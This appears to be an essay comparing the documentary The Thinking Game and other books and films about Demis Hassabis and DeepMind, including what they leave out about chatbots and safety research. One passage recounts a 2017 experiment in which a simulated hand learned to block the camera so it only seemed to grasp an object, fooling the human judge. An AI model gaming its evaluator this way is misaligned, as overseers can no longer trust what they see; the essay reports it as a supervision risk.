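Kohs was in his fifth year of filming when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to Huxiu, which draws on the biography, DeepMind had been slow to take language models seriously because Hassabis doubted that language alone could lead to AGI. In the fall of 2019, a researcher who had joined from OpenAI wanted to warn Hassabis but could not reveal what OpenAI was building, so he sent him an article he had already published, "Language Is Enough". DeepMind was still working on StarCraft at the time, which takes up about seven minutes of the film.

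DeepMind began work on a large language model in 2020, aiming for 64 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a neural network learns in training. OpenAI soon released GPT-3, with 175 billion. DeepMind then built a model with 280 billion and described it in a paper at the end of 2021, but did not offer it to the public. In September 2022 it presented a chatbot, Sparrow. When Google needed a reply to ChatGPT a few months later, it used LaMDA, renamed Bard, instead of Sparrow.

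Hassabis's conversations with Mallaby record his mood in those months. In about the spring of 2023, when Google was merging its two labs, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime", and said that OpenAI and Microsoft had "literally parked the tanks on the lawn". Huxiu also reports him saying that products would not distract him from AGI and that he was really a product designer, not a scientist. In *The Thinking Game*, a mentor who got to know him after the sale says almost the opposite, that he is "fundamentally" a scientist and an unusual person to find in a tech company. Both descriptions may be true, since Hassabis designed games before he did research, but the film includes only the mentor's.

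Google DeepMind was open about its turn to products. In its own account of the merged lab, it boasts of "a new era of consumer AI systems", including Bard, and looks forward to more products as well as research breakthroughs. The filmmakers also had time to include the change, since the film opens with a summit held seven months after the merger. They probably left it out because it spoiled the story. The film was about patient researchers who solve a great problem in biology, and it would have been awkward to add that they had fallen behind on chatbots and that Google had assigned them to catch up. DeepMind would have preferred to leave that out too, so the needs of the story can't be separated from DeepMind's interests here.

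### Safety research that would have flattered the lab

The films leave out DeepMind's technical safety research. The lab had researchers working on how to make AI systems do what people want, and showing them would have made it look responsible.

The film leaves out an experiment that would have suited it particularly well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, published in 2017 by researchers from DeepMind, including Legg, and from OpenAI, addresses the problem behind the film's drunken walker. A person watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and chose the clip in each pair that looked closer to the goal. A neural network learned to predict those choices, and the robot trained with the predictions as its reward. After about 900 choices, which took less than an hour of a person's time, a one-legged robot had learned to do backflips without anyone writing a formula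 for a backflip.

The work also exposed a danger. A simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to move between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The person judging the clips rewarded this behavior. The example is clear and slightly comic, it shows why a capable system could be hard to supervise, and the films could have shown it in about a minute.

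The method later became central to chatbots. Huxiu credits OpenAI with pioneering it and says it helped make ChatGPT possible, so including DeepMind's part in the work would also have linked the film to the biggest AI story of the period. If DeepMind had been set on flattering itself, it would have asked for this to be included. More likely, Kohs never took up the subject, or found that it needed too much explanation for test audiences who were already struggling with the science. Its absence is good evidence that ordinary storytelling choices account for some of what the film omits about control.

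### A biography with access and a history without it

Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who has written about hedge funds and central banks, got access in much the same way as Kohs. *Book Review: The Infinity Machine*, on Substack, quotes him as saying that he "negotiated deep access" to Hassabis and DeepMind in November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out. So Hassabis agreed to the book before he knew that it would cover the most difficult months of his career. The two men talked for more than thirty hours, about fourteen times the length of Hassabis's conversation with Lex Fridman, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*.

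The book's page at the Council and Apple TV's listing for *The Thinking Game* both use the phrase "unprecedented access". The book's claim is slightly overstated, because Kohs had already been filming in the lab for about four years when Mallaby reached his agreement.

Google funded and owns the film, but nothing suggests that it paid for the biography, which Penguin Press published in March 2026. It is unclear whether Hassabis could ask for changes to Mallaby's text, or who had the final cut of the film. Mallaby could also include far more, since his book's 480 pages probably contain over ten times as many words as people speak in the 84-minute film.

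Mallaby's choice of sources matters more than the book's length. Hassabis cooperated, but Mallaby also drew on people whom Hassabis might not have chosen, including Hassabis's estranged co-founder, rivals, and academic pioneers who now fear for human survival. The book covers Suleyman's campaign for an ethics board, Hassabis's own doubts about whether such a board would work in a crisis, and the sense of being under attack in 2023. A chapter called "Project Mario" is very probably about the plan for independence. Mallaby also gives his own view of the race, writing that once consumers had embraced ChatGPT, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled".

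The biography is biased toward Hassabis, as tends to happen when a writer spends thirty hours with a brilliant and likeable man. Like the film's AlphaFold story, its later chapters move from humiliation to victory, with titles that run from "RaceGPT" and "We're cooked" to "Comeback, and beyond". Five months after publication, Hassabis gave up the job he had come back to defend.

Olson's *Supremacy* came out in September 2024, three months after the film's premiere. It follows Hassabis and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, side by side, and relies heavily on former employees of their companies, many of them unnamed. Hassabis had given her no access that he could withdraw, and nobody at Google could change her text. But readers can't judge sources they can't identify, and people who talk to reporters about a former employer are often unhappy with it. An outsider's book also can't show what the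 work was like on an ordinary day.

Olson, who had no inside access, reported the failure of the independence talks in 2021, almost five years before the biography, for which Hassabis gave interviews. Once the failure was public, he had much less to lose by discussing it with a biographer, so the biography may owe some of its frankness to Olson's reporting.

### Two documentaries from 2026

Independent filmmakers have since made documentaries about the dangers of AI. In *The AI Doc*, which reached American cinemas in March 2026, director Daniel Roher presents himself as an anxious man about to become a father and puts his worries to the heads of several leading labs, including Hassabis, Altman and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The audience can test Hassabis's answers against those of his competitors and of people who think all the labs should stop. But Roher had only an interview with Hassabis,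 rather than years of access, so the film reveals little about how he works.

Nick Holt's *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About* premiered in June 2026 at Tribeca, where both of Kohs's films had opened. Weitzman's review for TheWrap, *‘AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About’ Review* (2026), describes scientists, programmers and entrepreneurs who have dramatically changed their minds about AI, starting with Geoffrey Hinton, who says that his main mission now is to warn people. Weitzman came away more frightened of the humans who made and spread the technology than of the technology itself. Holt's structure shows changes of mind that are hard to see in *The Thinking Game*, where remarks from different years mostly run together without dates.

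### What only Kohs recorded

None of these works can replace the footage Kohs shot before anyone knew the outcome. In *The Thinking Game*, a researcher in 2018 asks to see the real structure of a protein next to the team's prediction and finds it "a lot more cylindrical than I thought". Another worries that the team will take the field "from really bad answers to moderately bad answers". The crew also filmed the team learning in 2020 that it had succeeded, and Google used that scene to advertise the film's free release.

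The film's early company talks are older than Kohs's involvement, so he must have found them in archives. Some come from public events, such as the one where a host introduces Legg as a mathematician who also trained in classical ballet. Others seem to be from inside DeepMind, including a welcome speech that describes the mission as building "the world's first general learning machine" and the joke about Musk as a new investor. The speaker made that joke before Musk helped found OpenAI as a counterweight to DeepMind, so hindsight couldn't have shaped it, which makes the clip better evidence than any later recollection.

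In *AlphaGo*, Lee Sedol politely asks Hassabis on a video call before the match how much stronger the program has become since it beat Fan Hui. Hassabis replies that he can't say too much, but it is significantly stronger, and proposes that they exchange a chess lesson for a Go lesson.

The film also shows a team deciding whether a flawed system is ready, which AI companies almost never let anyone see. The engineers in London have a new version of AlphaGo, number 18, and agree to use it only if it is a significant improvement. Some of the tests have gone wrong, rerunning them has put the team about a day behind, and the known fault is still there. Someone suggests that they be realistic and freeze the code, and two colleagues then fly to Seoul with version 18 on a laptop. Teams releasing much more powerful systems have also faced fixed dates, incomplete tests and faults that nobody fully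 understood.

During the fifth game, someone in the control room reads out 91 percent, apparently the program's confidence in its position. The engineers don't trust the figure, and they look for reassurance in reports that the Korean commentators think AlphaGo is ahead. Then one of the engineers announces that the program is about to resign. He lets the others believe it for a moment, then admits he is joking and says he has been waiting two years to do that.
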